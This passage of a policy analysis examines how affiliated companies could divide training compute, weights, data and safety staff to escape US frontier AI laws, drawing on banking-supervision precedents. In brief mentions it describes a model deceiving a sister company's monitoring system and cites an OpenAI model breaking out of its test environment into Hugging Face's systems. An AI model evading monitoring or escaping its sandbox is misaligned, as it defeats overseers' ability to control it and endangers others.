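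For about 15 months from October 2023, American policy also covered companies in C's position. Executive Order 14110, the source of the 10^26 threshold, required the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies that were developing very capable models or showed an intent to. The reports had to describe training plans, safety tests, and who owned and possessed the weights. Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

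*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025) gives the order's provisional threshold for a data centre as a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. If each of the 30,000 chips in the earlier example had a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, their combined capacity would be 3×10^19, well short of the threshold, yet they could still train a frontier model.

The order defined a cluster as machines in one data centre with fast connections between them, so H could not have turned one cluster into two by transferring ownership of half the racks to another company. Each owner might still have argued that it possessed only part of a cluster.

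In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports from companies that carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, obtained a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. The department expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. President Trump revoked the order four months later, and Commerce never finalised the rule.

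The government would have learned from the cluster reports that H's group owned enough chips to train a model, though the reports would not have been enough to determine who had trained one. None of the three state laws requires such a report from a company that only owns the chips.

### Which models are close enough to the threshold

The division between L and C follows a natural boundary, because pretraining and reinforcement learning are separate stages that often involve different teams. How large a model this boundary could keep outside the definition depends on how the compute is divided. Neither company exceeds the threshold as long as

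total compute ≤ T ÷ (share of the larger stage)

For H's model, where pretraining took two-thirds of the compute, the maximum is 1.5×10^26. If the two stages were equal, it would be 2×10^26, the most that any division between two companies allows.

Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has varied widely. DeepSeek's cost figures suggest that R1's additional training cost about a twentieth as much as V3, the model it was built on. A chart from xAI's July 2025 launch of Grok 4 suggested that xAI had spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Caputo had argued earlier that year that companies were turning to reasoning methods because pretraining was giving smaller returns. If reinforcement learning keeps growing, one company can pretrain a larger model and a sister company can do the reinforcement learning while each stays under the threshold, but the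 model's total compute can never exceed twice the threshold.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated that training Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 operations. If two affiliates had divided that equally, each share would have been 2.5 times the American threshold. Epoch had found earlier that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. If that continued after Grok 4, the largest models of late 2026 took roughly 4×10^27 to 5×10^27 operations, and a group would need at least 40 companies to keep each share of one run from exceeding the threshold. This extrapolation is uncertain because developers rarely publish their figures and progress doesn't always require a larger run. Epoch thought, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5 had taken less compute than the older GPT-4.5.

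Splitting training compute between affiliates, then, is hardly a realistic way to keep the biggest training runs outside the rules. It matters for models trained with between one and a few times 10^26 operations, and there may soon be many of those. A note on the legal publishing site JD Supra cites a forecast of around 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. Most will probably be closer to the threshold than to the record for training compute, since far more developers can afford a run of 2×10^26 operations than one twenty times larger.

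Only some developers would gain much from dividing a training run between affiliates. A small independent lab that did so would avoid little more than a short product report and incident reports. A group with over $500 million in revenue would also avoid the framework, the risk summaries and the fines. The gap in the rules is therefore most likely to matter for a large company, perhaps one whose main business isn't AI, with a lab some way behind the leaders.

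## Moving weights, data and staff between affiliates

After training, even a lab that clearly counts as a large frontier developer gives model weights to its sister companies, shares security staff with them and receives data about users from them. The American laws attach duties to some of these exchanges, but their drafters seem to have pictured a single company dealing with outsiders. Suppose the lab L has done all 1.2×10^26 operations itself, so nobody disputes its status, and it gives a copy of the finished weights to its sister company P.

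### Whether a sister company is a third party

In all three states and in the federal bill, to "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available "to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A developer must publish its model report before or when it deploys a new model. None of the four texts defines a third party, so it is unclear whether L deploys the model by giving it to P.

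In ordinary legal usage, P is a third party because it is a separate person from L. L's report would then be due as soon as P received the weights, even if nobody outside the group would see the model for another year. P's revenue makes L a large developer, so the report would also have to summarise L's assessments of catastrophic risk. L might have to reveal a product months before its launch. The state laws let a developer redact trade secrets but not postpone the report. The U.S. House of Representatives' text allows a delay when a developer deploys a model confidentially for security or national security reasons, provided the Department of Commerce gets the report on time.

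If the group counts as one party, L has deployed nothing and owes no report yet. When P starts selling access to the model, L could argue that it still hasn't deployed it, because P is the company making it available to outsiders. P isn't a frontier developer. A court would probably reject L's argument, since L reached the public through P, and any group with a sales company could otherwise avoid model reports for good. The group would also be treating P as an insider when it receives the weights and as a separate company when it sells access. EU rules on supply within a group encourage a similar inconsistency.

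The wording mostly favours treating P as a third party. The drafters defined "affiliate" but did not exclude affiliates from the definition of "deploy". Illinois and the federal bill also call a developer's auditor a "third party", and forbid the developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. That ban would be unnecessary if "third party" already excluded financially connected companies. However, the model report must give a release date and a way for people to contact the developer, which suggests that the drafters had a public launch in mind.

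A large developer has to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When sister companies are treated as third parties, L could hire an evaluation company owned by H and truthfully report that a third party had tested the model. The Illinois ban on financial interests might not exclude this sister company as an auditor, because sister companies usually own no shares in each other, but the requirement that the audit be independent and follow accepted auditing standards probably would.

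Handing over a model mainly for development or evaluation isn't deployment, so L can send the weights to the chip company C for more training without publishing anything. The Illinois General Assembly's text adds research to the permitted purposes. The exception fits P less well if P is building an app, because P is then developing the app rather than the model, and combining a model with other software is one of the uses that count as deployment. L also has to watch for changes of purpose, because it can hardly keep relying on the exception if P receives the weights for testing in March and is using them to answer customers' complaints by June.

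### Use inside the group

Large developers must regularly send the authorities risk summaries that cover "internal use" of their models, another term that the four texts don't define. AI companies often use a new model for their own coding and research before they sell it, and a model that evades oversight could do harm at that stage. Suppose P's engineers use L's unreleased model as a coding agent.

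| Reading of the law | L's public model report | L's summaries of internal use |
|---|---|---|
| P is a third party | Due when P gets the weights | Need not cover P's use |
| P is not a third party, and "internal" means inside the group | Not yet due | Must cover any assessment of P's use |
| P is not a third party, and "internal" means inside L | Not yet due | Need not cover P's use |

Under the reading in the last row, P's engineers could use the model for years without L filing either kind of report. That reading is hard to defend because it draws the boundary around the group when defining deployment but around the company when defining internal use. The state laws require L's framework to cover risk reviews before L decides "to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally", which suggests that those are the only two possibilities. A regulator could fairly conclude that any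 use that isn't deployment is internal.

The federal bill makes this less clear by providing for reports on "internally deployed models", a phrase that makes little sense if deployment always involves an outsider. The drafters probably slipped into the usage of engineers, who say "deploy" whenever a model goes into service, though the phrase might describe P's situation exactly.

Even if the summaries must cover P's use, L can assess only what it knows about. The risk from a coding agent depends heavily on which systems it can change and whether anyone reviews its work, and P decides both.

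### Who guards the weights, and who owns them

A large developer's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The duty applies whether P counts as internal or external, but it covers only unauthorised acts. L can authorise a transfer to P, which has no framework of its own, and a second copy of the weights will then sit on P's servers. L could extend its security rules to P by contract, and a careful regulator would expect it to, but L might instead claim that weights it has given to P are no longer "unreleased". That argument would fail under the federal bill, which uses the word "nonpublic" instead.

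The state laws and the federal bill also differ on theft. If hackers copied the weights from P's servers, the state laws would treat this as a critical safety incident only if it led to death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The federal bill would count any unauthorised access to the weights.

The duty to renew a disclosure statement when a frontier model changes owner is easy to avoid. L can keep ownership and give P a permanent, exclusive licence, which has almost the same practical effect. Even if L sells the model, the renewed statement may reveal very little, because none of the items listed in the New York State Senate's text concerns models. Unless the state's form requires more, L could sell its best model to P and refile the old statement with a new date.

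A sale would also make it less clear who reports incidents, because a developer has to report those involving "its frontier models". L could say that the model now belongs to P, and P could say that it never trained a frontier model. The better reading is that L's models are the ones L trained, since training is what makes L a developer. L would then be responsible for a model that it neither owns nor runs. Such a transfer wouldn't be suspicious in itself, because groups often move software and patents into a separate company for tax reasons.

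### When the developer learns of an incident

California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident runs from "discovering" it. The 72-hour deadline in Illinois and the federal bill runs from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. New York uses the same 72-hour test but adds another trigger, "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", without specifying who must make the determination. If parent company H's security chief concludes that there has been an incident, New York's 72-hour period may start even if nobody at L has heard about it.

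Elsewhere, the question is when L itself has learned something, which it can do only through people. Under the general American rule, set out in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a company has notice of what its agents know if the knowledge is material to their duties to the company. An agent is anyone who acts on the company's behalf and under its control, including employees and some contractors. One exception covers agents who owe someone else a duty to keep the fact secret.

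P's engineers are P's agents, and L doesn't automatically know what they know just because P and L have the same owner. Suppose a service company, S, employs a security team that monitors L's models under a contract with L. The team is probably L's agent for this purpose, so L learns of an incident when the team does. If the team also works for P and has promised to keep P's problems confidential, L could invoke the exception for secrets, but a judge would be suspicious of such a promise between companies with one owner. The law is less predictable when a director sits on both boards and hears about the incident at a P board meeting.

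The difference can decide whether a report is late. Suppose one of P's engineers sees signs of an incident on Monday, and the shared team confirms it at noon on Tuesday but doesn't tell L's head of safety until noon on Friday. If the team's knowledge counts as L's, the 72 hours end at noon on Friday, just as L's head of safety learns of the incident. If only the knowledge of L's own employees counts, L has until noon the following Monday.

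Legislators have dealt with this more carefully in other fields. Under the American rules on health records, a hospital is treated as knowing about a data breach once any employee or agent knows, or would have known with reasonable diligence. A contractor that handles the records must also notify the hospital. The EU's GDPR requires a company that processes data for a customer to report a breach to that customer without undue delay, and regulators count the customer's 72-hour reporting deadline from when it receives that report. The frontier AI laws do not require P, C or S to tell L anything.

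One type of incident could go unreported even if L knew everything. The laws cover a model that uses deception to undermine the controls or monitoring of "its frontier developer". If the coding agent deceives P's monitoring system but not L's, its conduct falls outside the literal wording. It might still count as a loss of control, but under the state laws, that requires a death or an injury.

### Safety researchers on another company's payroll

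Employees are often the first to notice that a lab has hidden a danger, so California and Illinois protect some of them from retaliation. California's SB 53, as archived by AGORA, defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Covered employees may warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people at work about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

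Suppose S also employs the group's safety researchers, and one who tests L's models tells California's attorney general that a model is dangerous. She is arguably a covered employee, because the definition doesn't specify which company must employ her. The ban on retaliation prevents L from punishing her or signing a contract that would silence her. But the ban binds only frontier developers, and S, the company that can dismiss her, isn't one.

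If L asked S to dismiss her, she could argue that L had retaliated. If S acted alone or on H's orders, she would need to show that L was responsible in some other way. American employment law offers two doctrines that might help:

- Under the joint-employer doctrine, two companies can both be a worker's employer if both control matters such as pay, supervision and dismissal.
- Under the integrated-enterprise test, several companies can count as a single employer. Courts look at common ownership, common management, how far the businesses are intertwined and whether one office controls labour relations, and they usually give the last factor the most weight.

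Treating L as a joint employer would make its role in her work more obvious, but S still wouldn't be a frontier developer. The integrated-enterprise test is more useful to her because, if it were met, a dismissal by S would be an act of a single employer that includes L. H's companies clearly share an owner, so the result would probably depend on who controls hiring and firing. Courts developed both doctrines for other employment laws and might not extend them to SB 53.

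An older section of California's Labor Code covers part of this gap. It forbids employers to punish an employee for reporting a violation of state or federal law to the government, and its wording doesn't require the employer to be the violator. So S can't lawfully punish the researcher for reporting to the government that L has broken SB 53. But if she reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, she has to rely on SB 53, which binds only L.

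Employees on loan can lose whistleblower protection whichever company lends them. If L lends a researcher to P, L still may not retaliate against her. But SB 53 covers warnings about the *developer's* activities, and L could argue that P's careless use of the model isn't one of them. If P lends an engineer to L to work on safety, she is a covered employee during the loan, but SB 53 would not stop P from denying her a promotion when she returns.

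An individual contractor may legally count as an "employee", because California presumes that a paid worker is one unless the hirer can show, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business. An AI lab would struggle to show that testing its own models is outside its usual business, although the state exempts some professional and business-to-business services. Staff of an outside testing firm remain that firm's employees. The vetoed SB 1047 expressly included contractors, subcontractors and some unpaid advisers. Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

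SB 53 also requires large developers to offer an internal channel for anonymous reports. L must share these reports with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone accused in a report. If H made the dangerous decision, L's directors may be unable to reverse it, and nothing requires L to pass the report to H.

Illinois uses California's definition of a covered employee but provides weaker remedies. In California, a worker can ask a court for an injunction and recover legal fees. Once the worker shows that their report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. The Illinois General Assembly's text has none of these provisions, and its list of penalties omits retaliation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the enacted law also disclaims any private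 right of action, so the worker would have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, although the state's general labour law protects many independent contractors as well as employees.

### The federal whistleblower bills

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a pending bill by Senator Chuck Grassley, has almost the opposite gap from California's law. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and defines an employer as anyone who pays such a person for work. S pays the researcher, so S could not punish her for warning Congress or a regulator about L's model. But L doesn't pay her directly, so if L had her removed from the project or blacklisted her, it could argue that it wasn't her employer.

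The bill protects internal warnings only if they go to a supervisor or a suitable colleague at the worker's own employer. It would protect the researcher if she told her manager at S, who may know nothing about the model, but as written it might not protect her if she told L's head of safety, who could stop the model's release.

| Text | Workers covered | Who may not retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and Illinois SB 315 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | The frontier developer |
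| New York RAISE Act | No provision of its own | No provision of its own |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and independent contractors, including former ones | Whoever pays the worker |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | No provision | No provision |

The Senate bill is broader in subject matter than SB 53. It covers a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An employee who foresaw this might reasonably have called it a substantial danger without expecting it to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a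 billion dollars of damage, California's minimum for a catastrophic risk.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of the bill by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), identifies the same problem for researchers at independent testing organisations, who have no employment contract with the lab they examine. The analysis proposes covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and extending the ban on retaliation to any entity that can influence the person's work through a written contract. These changes would protect the researcher at S against L, as long as the group had put its arrangements in writing.

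Congress has already had to extend one whistleblower law to cover employees of affiliates. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of listed companies when they reported fraud. Gitau and colleagues recount that the Department of Labor's narrow readings led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary. In 2010 Congress added subsidiaries and affiliates whose finances appear in the listed company's consolidated accounts. In 2014 the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* that the act also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. The case concerned mutual funds, which are publicly registered but typically have no employees and rely on private management firms for all their work. A lab would have a similar structure if all its researchers worked for a separate service company.

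In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, Sayidali and colleagues report. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the broader draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, also had a section against retaliation. Workers could not have waived their rights by contract, and remedies would have included double back pay, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The sponsors left the section out of the FRONTIER Act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would still let any member of the public, including employees, report an incident confidentially, but it would not protect employees if their employer found out.

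### Data and research findings

Data and research findings can improve a sister company's models without affecting any of the size tests. When P sends L a billion user conversations, the transfer uses no training compute. If P charges nothing, it earns no revenue from the transfer, and the state tests combine the two companies' revenue anyway. The federal spending test counts money spent on AI development, but P may have collected the conversations by running its ordinary business.

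Conversations show which tasks people want done and where the model fails. When users correct an answer, rewrite it or give up, L can use their reactions as training examples or as a signal for reinforcement learning. A competitor would have to pay people to produce such data. P can also give L its models' outputs, which L could use for distillation.

Research findings may be worth even more. A lab that has run hundreds of failed experiments knows which data to leave out and which settings make a large run unstable. The benefit can be expressed as

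equivalent compute = operations used × efficiency gain

If L finds a training method that needs half as many operations and shares it with C, C can use 9×10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold, to match a model that took 1.8×10^26 by the older method. Researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the shared method puts C about eight months ahead of published research.

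This weakness comes mainly from the fixed threshold, because L could use the same method to train a second, smaller model itself, and that model wouldn't be a frontier model either. The group structure also lets C benefit from L's experiments without being a frontier developer. A regulator looking at C alone would see a fairly modest training run.

X shared data with xAI, which was its sister company until March 2025. From the start, xAI advertised that its chatbot Grok had real-time knowledge from X. In July 2024 users noticed that X had turned on a default setting that allowed their posts to be used in training Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X in the EU, took X to court in August. X agreed to stop using personal data that it had collected from Europeans' public posts between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and made the commitment permanent in September. In April 2025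 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training.

When X and xAI merged, Musk said they would "combine the data, models, compute, distribution and talent". A few months later, X changed its terms to forbid outside developers from training large AI models on its posts. xAI therefore had access to data that X could withhold from xAI's competitors. None of this shows an attempt to avoid frontier AI rules, because the sharing began before any of the three state laws existed and Grok 4 was well above the compute threshold.

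Privacy law limited the sharing in Europe. The GDPR treats each company in a group as separate, so X needs a legal basis to give personal data to a sister company, just as it would for an unrelated one. The law's preamble accepts that groups may have a legitimate interest in sharing data for internal administration, but training a chatbot hardly qualifies. California's privacy law is more lenient towards some groups, because it treats a parent or subsidiary that shares a company's brand and its consumers' data as part of the same business. Consumers can object to the sale of their data to third parties, and the law, unlike SB 53, defines "third party".

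The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further for the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers. They may not combine personal data from a core service, such as a social network, with data from their other services unless the user consents. This rule limits what Google and Meta can do within their groups. It doesn't apply to X, because the European Commission decided in October 2024 that X wasn't an important enough gateway between businesses and consumers.

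These rules protect personal data, so they don't stop L from telling C how to train a better model. American competition law can restrict exchanges of sensitive information between independent rivals, but it mostly doesn't restrict them within a group. In *Copperweld* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire with each other under the main antitrust statute, and lower courts have generally applied this reasoning to wholly owned sister companies.

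## What banking supervision learned about company groups

American competition law mostly leaves dealings inside a company group alone, but banking law restricts them. A bank may lend only a limited amount to its parent and sister companies and must deal with them on market terms, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank) oversees the whole group. Congress built this system in stages, often after companies had found a way around the existing rules.

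### Two gaps in the Bank Holding Company Act

For much of the twentieth century, American banks could not open branches in other states. The ban applied to each bank separately, so a holding company could own one bank in Oregon and another in Nevada. Holding companies could also own businesses that a bank could not run. Transamerica, the company Congress most wanted to restrain, owned banks in five western states, as well as insurers, a fish packer and a taxi business.

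The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 applied only to parent companies that controlled at least two banks. It put them under the Fed's supervision and made them give up most of their other businesses. *That Which We Call a Bank* (Omarova and Tahyar, 2011) shows that Congress left out one-bank companies on purpose. Owners of small-town banks often owned other local firms, and their lobby was among the law's strongest supporters. According to Federal Reserve History's *Bank Holding Company Act of 1956*, a law that covered one-bank companies would have been nearly impossible to pass.

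Large banks then used the exemption themselves by creating parent companies that each owned one bank and could buy almost anything else. There were about 117 one-bank holding companies in 1956 and more than 890 by the end of 1969, when their banks held 43 percent of all deposits in insured commercial banks. The U.S. Congress ended the exemption with the *Bank Holding Company Act Amendments of 1970*, which covered any company with control over "any bank".

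The same amendments opened another gap. The 1956 Act originally defined a bank by its charter, and from 1966 it defined one as an institution that took deposits customers could withdraw on demand. In 1970 Congress added the condition that the institution also make commercial loans, apparently to spare a single Boston trust company. A retailer could now buy a bank, stop its commercial lending and remain outside the Act. Lawyers called such an institution a "nonbank bank".

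Few companies acquired nonbank banks until the 1980s, when Sears, J.C. Penney, Merrill Lynch and others did. Deposits at the one Sears owned grew from $27 million to $1.05 billion within a year. Omarova and Tahyar report that by 1987 there were more than 200 nonbank banks, and over 200 more applications were pending.

The Fed had tried to solve the problem in 1984 by defining "demand deposit" and "commercial loan" more broadly. In *Board of Governors v. Dimension Financial Corp.* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down the definitions because the Fed had "no power to correct flaws that it perceives in the statute". Congress then passed the *Competitive Equality Banking Act of 1987*, which extended the statute's definition of a bank to nearly all banks with federal deposit insurance but let existing nonbank banks continue under restrictions. The Senate Banking Committee (1988) later complained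 in a letter to the Fed's chairman that the owners of these nonbank banks were trying to weaken the restrictions through "interpretation".

The 1987 law also exempted some kinds of insured institution, including industrial loan companies, most of which are in Utah. The Fed's group supervision still does not cover their parent companies. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks that compete with industrial loan companies, complains about this in *Tangled Up in Technicalities*.

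California and New York define a frontier developer by a similar pair of conditions, one about training and one about using compute. Their laws don't cover a company that meets only one condition, much as the Bank Holding Company Act didn't cover a bank that made no commercial loans. *Dimension* was a federal case and doesn't bind New York's courts on New York law, but it suggests that a court could strike down a regulation if the state's AI office used one to add affiliates' compute to the definition.

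Congress took 14 years to close the first gap and 17 to close the second. By then, so many companies relied on the gaps that both of the laws closing them included concessions for existing owners. A legislature would face less opposition if it amended a frontier AI law before company groups had organised themselves around its wording.

### BCCI and the Basel standards

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), founded in 1972, had two main banks, one registered in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands. A holding company in Luxembourg owned both, and managers ran much of the business from London. Luxembourg supervised the bank registered there but had no authority over the holding company, which was not legally a bank. Until 1987 the two banks also had different auditors. BCCI could move bad loans and losses between the banks, and nobody outside the group saw both sets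 of books.

BCCI also had a secret American business. In 1981 the Fed let a group of Middle Eastern investors buy a bank holding company in Washington, after assurances that BCCI would not control it. Several of the investors were holding shares for BCCI. The Fed had a broad legal test of control, but it had applied the test to false information.

Supervisors from several countries began meeting about BCCI in the late 1980s. In July 1991 they closed the bank, which by then operated in about 70 countries and had hidden enormous losses.

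The Basel Committee, a forum of bank supervisors from the main industrial countries, responded a year later. The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) don't mention BCCI by name, but they address its structure:

- A home-country authority capable of consolidated supervision should oversee every international bank and banking group.
- A bank needs consent from both its home and host authorities before it opens an office or subsidiary abroad.
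- The home authority must be able to collect information from the group's foreign operations.
- If a host authority finds that any of this is missing, it can restrict the bank's local business or refuse to let it open.

The first standard includes a power that frontier AI laws lack. The home authority should be able to prevent "corporate affiliations or structures" that obstruct supervision or the preparation of consolidated accounts. The authority doesn't have to prove that a group adopted a confusing structure to evade anything.

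The standards were not binding law, so their effect depended on what each country did. *Basle Committee minimum standards*, a 1992 article in a George Washington University law journal, argued that they did little to improve supervision and left gaps that banks could use. The committee acknowledged practical problems, and a joint working group with offshore supervisors made 29 recommendations for solving them in the Basel Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996). The committee has since replaced the 1992 standards.

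### Supervising the group as a whole

Under consolidated supervision, a parent company that controls a bank must register with the Fed. It then reports the group's finances as though the companies were one, adding up the assets and debts of every subsidiary and cancelling out what the companies owe one another. The Fed compares the group's capital, the owners' money available to absorb losses, with the risks of the whole group.

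Suppose investors put $10 billion into a parent company, which invests all of it in a bank. The parent's own accounts show $10 billion of capital, and so do the bank's. Adding the two figures would suggest that the group could survive losses of $20 billion, when it can survive only $10 billion. Consolidated accounts remove this double counting.

The Fed can also examine subsidiaries that aren't banks, and it keeps teams of examiners assigned to the largest groups. Securities firms and insurers within a group also have their own regulators, so the Fed supervises the group alongside those regulators.

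### Limits on deals with affiliates

Sections 23A and 23B of the Federal Reserve Act protect a bank from the other companies in its group. Deposit insurance lets a bank raise money cheaply, and its owners might be tempted to pass that money to a struggling sister company. Section 23A, which dates from 1933, limits how much a bank can pass to its sister companies, and Section 23B, which Congress added in 1987, governs the terms.

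Section 23A applies to "covered transactions", which include loans to an affiliate, purchases of its assets or securities, and guarantees of its debts. If K is the bank's capital and surplus, then

covered transactions with any one affiliate ≤ 0.10 × K

covered transactions with all affiliates together ≤ 0.20 × K

Take a bank with $10 billion in capital and surplus. It may have up to $1 billion in covered transactions with any one affiliate and $2 billion with all of them. Its parent also owns a leasing company, and the bank makes these deals:

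| Deal | Amount | Running total for the leasing company |
|---|---|---|
| The bank lends the leasing company money | $600 million | $600 million |
| The bank buys car loans from it | $250 million | $850 million |
| The bank guarantees its debt to a supplier | $100 million | $950 million |
| The bank lends to an unrelated property firm, which uses the money to buy the leasing company's offices | $80 million | $1.03 billion |

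The last deal exceeds the limit by $30 million, although the borrower has no connection to the group. Under the attribution rule, a bank's transaction with anyone counts as a transaction with an affiliate to the extent that the proceeds go to the affiliate or benefit it. The bank could lend the property firm up to $50 million for the purchase. If it lent the full amount, it could enter no more covered transactions with the leasing company until some of the earlier deals were repaid or expired, but it would still have $1 billion available for other affiliates.

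The bank also needs collateral for its loan. If the leasing company pledges US government bonds, $600 million is enough. It must pledge $720 million of most other debt, or $780 million of shares or equipment, because these are harder to sell at full value in a crisis. The bank generally can't buy an affiliate's bad loans.

When a bank deals with an affiliate, section 23B requires terms at least as favourable to the bank as those it would get from an unrelated company. The section covers more kinds of deal than section 23A, including services the bank provides to affiliates and assets it sells them. If the bank's computer department does the leasing company's accounts, the bank has to charge for the work.

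Section 23A's limits have exceptions. They hardly restrict deals between banks with the same parent, and the Fed granted a series of exemptions during the 2007–09 financial crisis so that banks could support their affiliates. Omarova has argued elsewhere that those exemptions defeated the section's purpose when it mattered most.

### The parent's duty to support its bank

Limited liability would normally let a parent abandon a failing bank and lose only its investment. But since the 1980s, the Fed has expected parents to act as a "source of strength" for their banks. Bank owners disputed the Fed's power to demand this, and in 2010 Congress wrote the duty into the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires a parent to be able to provide financial assistance if its bank gets into difficulty. The duty also applies to the parents of industrial loan companies, which the Fed does not otherwise supervise.

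A separate 1991 law is more precise. When a bank's capital falls below the required level, the bank must submit a plan to restore it, and regulators can accept the plan only if the parent guarantees that the bank will comply. The guarantee is limited to 5 percent of the bank's assets, so the parent of a bank with $40 billion in assets could owe up to $2 billion.

### Counting affiliates' swaps together

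The closest financial precedent for adding up a group's training compute is the rule for dealers in swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments based on something like an interest rate or the price of oil. Companies that deal in swaps must register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) unless their dealing is small. The CFTC's *De Minimis Exception to the Swap Dealer Definition* (2018) sets the threshold at $8 billion in contract face value over the preceding 12 months.

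A company must add to its own swap dealing that of any entity that controls it, is controlled by it or is under common control with it. If three sister companies each deal in $3 billion of swaps, each must count $9 billion, so the group gains nothing by dividing the business among them. Swaps between majority-owned affiliates don't count, which avoids the dispute over internal sales that the AI laws' revenue tests could cause.

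The CFTC also lets a company leave the dealing of registered affiliates out of its count. If one of the three registers, the other two each count only $6 billion and can remain unregistered. This reasonably avoids three sets of paperwork, but it lets the group choose which company registers. An AI law that copied the rule would cover the holding company H's group, but H might register the chip company C while the research lab L made the important decisions.

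### How banks respond to thresholds

A rule for foreign banks shows how quickly groups can rearrange themselves. A foreign bank can operate in the United States through subsidiaries or through branches, which are legally part of the bank itself. In 2014 the Fed ordered foreign banks with at least $50 billion in American assets, not counting those held in branches, to place their American subsidiaries under a single intermediate holding company by July 2016. These holding companies, which did not include the branches, had to meet American capital requirements and pass stress tests.

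*Foreign banks' asset reallocation* (Paligorova and Temesvary, 2021) followed 14 banks from late 2014 to early 2018. It compared banks that had no American holding company before the rule with banks that already had one and so had little to change. After 2015, the affected banks' branch assets grew about 27 percent relative to the others, while the assets that the rule covered fell about 20 percent. The second estimate is statistically weaker and the sample is small, but the results held without two banks that had avoided the rule by shrinking.

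Individual banks made large changes. Société Générale fell below the $50 billion line between June 2015 and the end of that year, according to *The new US intermediate holding companies* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Deutsche Bank's former American holding company had $355 billion in assets at the end of 2011, and the one it set up under the rule reported $203 billion in 2016. The BIS warns that the rule may not explain the whole difference, because the comparison banks did more traditional banking.

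Kress (2021), in *Domesticating Foreign Finance*, found that the holding companies' assets fell by $230 billion between the third quarter of 2016 and the end of 2019, while the assets of foreign banks' American branches grew by $209 billion. Kress calls this a textbook case of regulatory arbitrage, in which firms move business to wherever the rules are lighter. Some of the European banks were also cutting back because of problems at home, but that doesn't explain why their American branches grew. The $50 billion threshold was still in the regulations in February 2026, according to a copy on CustomsMobile.

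The Fed counted the assets in only part of each foreign banking group, so the banks moved assets to the rest of the group without having to disguise anything. An AI law that counted a developer's subsidiaries but not its parent and sister companies would invite the same response.

Other studies look for "bunching", an unusual number of banks just below a threshold. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022) describes one such study, of the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to lend in poorer neighbourhoods. After a reform in the 1990s tied stricter requirements to $250 million in assets, banks bunched below that figure from 1996 to 2004, which they had not done between 1986 and 1993.

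In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022) found that banks bunched just below $10 billion and $50 billion in assets, where the Dodd-Frank Act imposed stricter rules. Banks did not bunch there before the Act, or at round numbers with no legal significance, such as $20 billion and $40 billion. From the amount of bunching, the researchers estimated that banks would give up the equivalent of a 0.41 percent tax on profits to avoid the rules at the first threshold, and a further 0.11 percent at the second. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the two together come to about $4.2 million a year, or the pay of 52 compliance officers.

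That is a small sum for such a bank, and much less than banks' own estimates of their compliance costs, but it was enough to change how large some banks chose to be. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) also found that assets and loans grew more slowly at banks just below the thresholds.

When regulators move a threshold, the bunching moves too. In 2019 they replaced the $50 billion threshold for large banks with several higher ones. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) found less bunching at $50 billion afterwards and new bunching just below $100 billion and $250 billion. Several banks still grew past the new thresholds.

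Bunching differs from splitting a company. These banks lost some business by staying smaller than they otherwise would have been, while L and C could divide a training run and still have the finished model. If banks will give up growth to save a few million dollars, some AI groups with models near the compute threshold would plausibly accept a little paperwork to avoid audits and public risk reports.

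Economists can find bunching among banks because every bank reports its assets in the same format. Few AI developers publish their training compute, so a cluster of models just below 10^26 operations could easily go unnoticed.

### What carries over to AI

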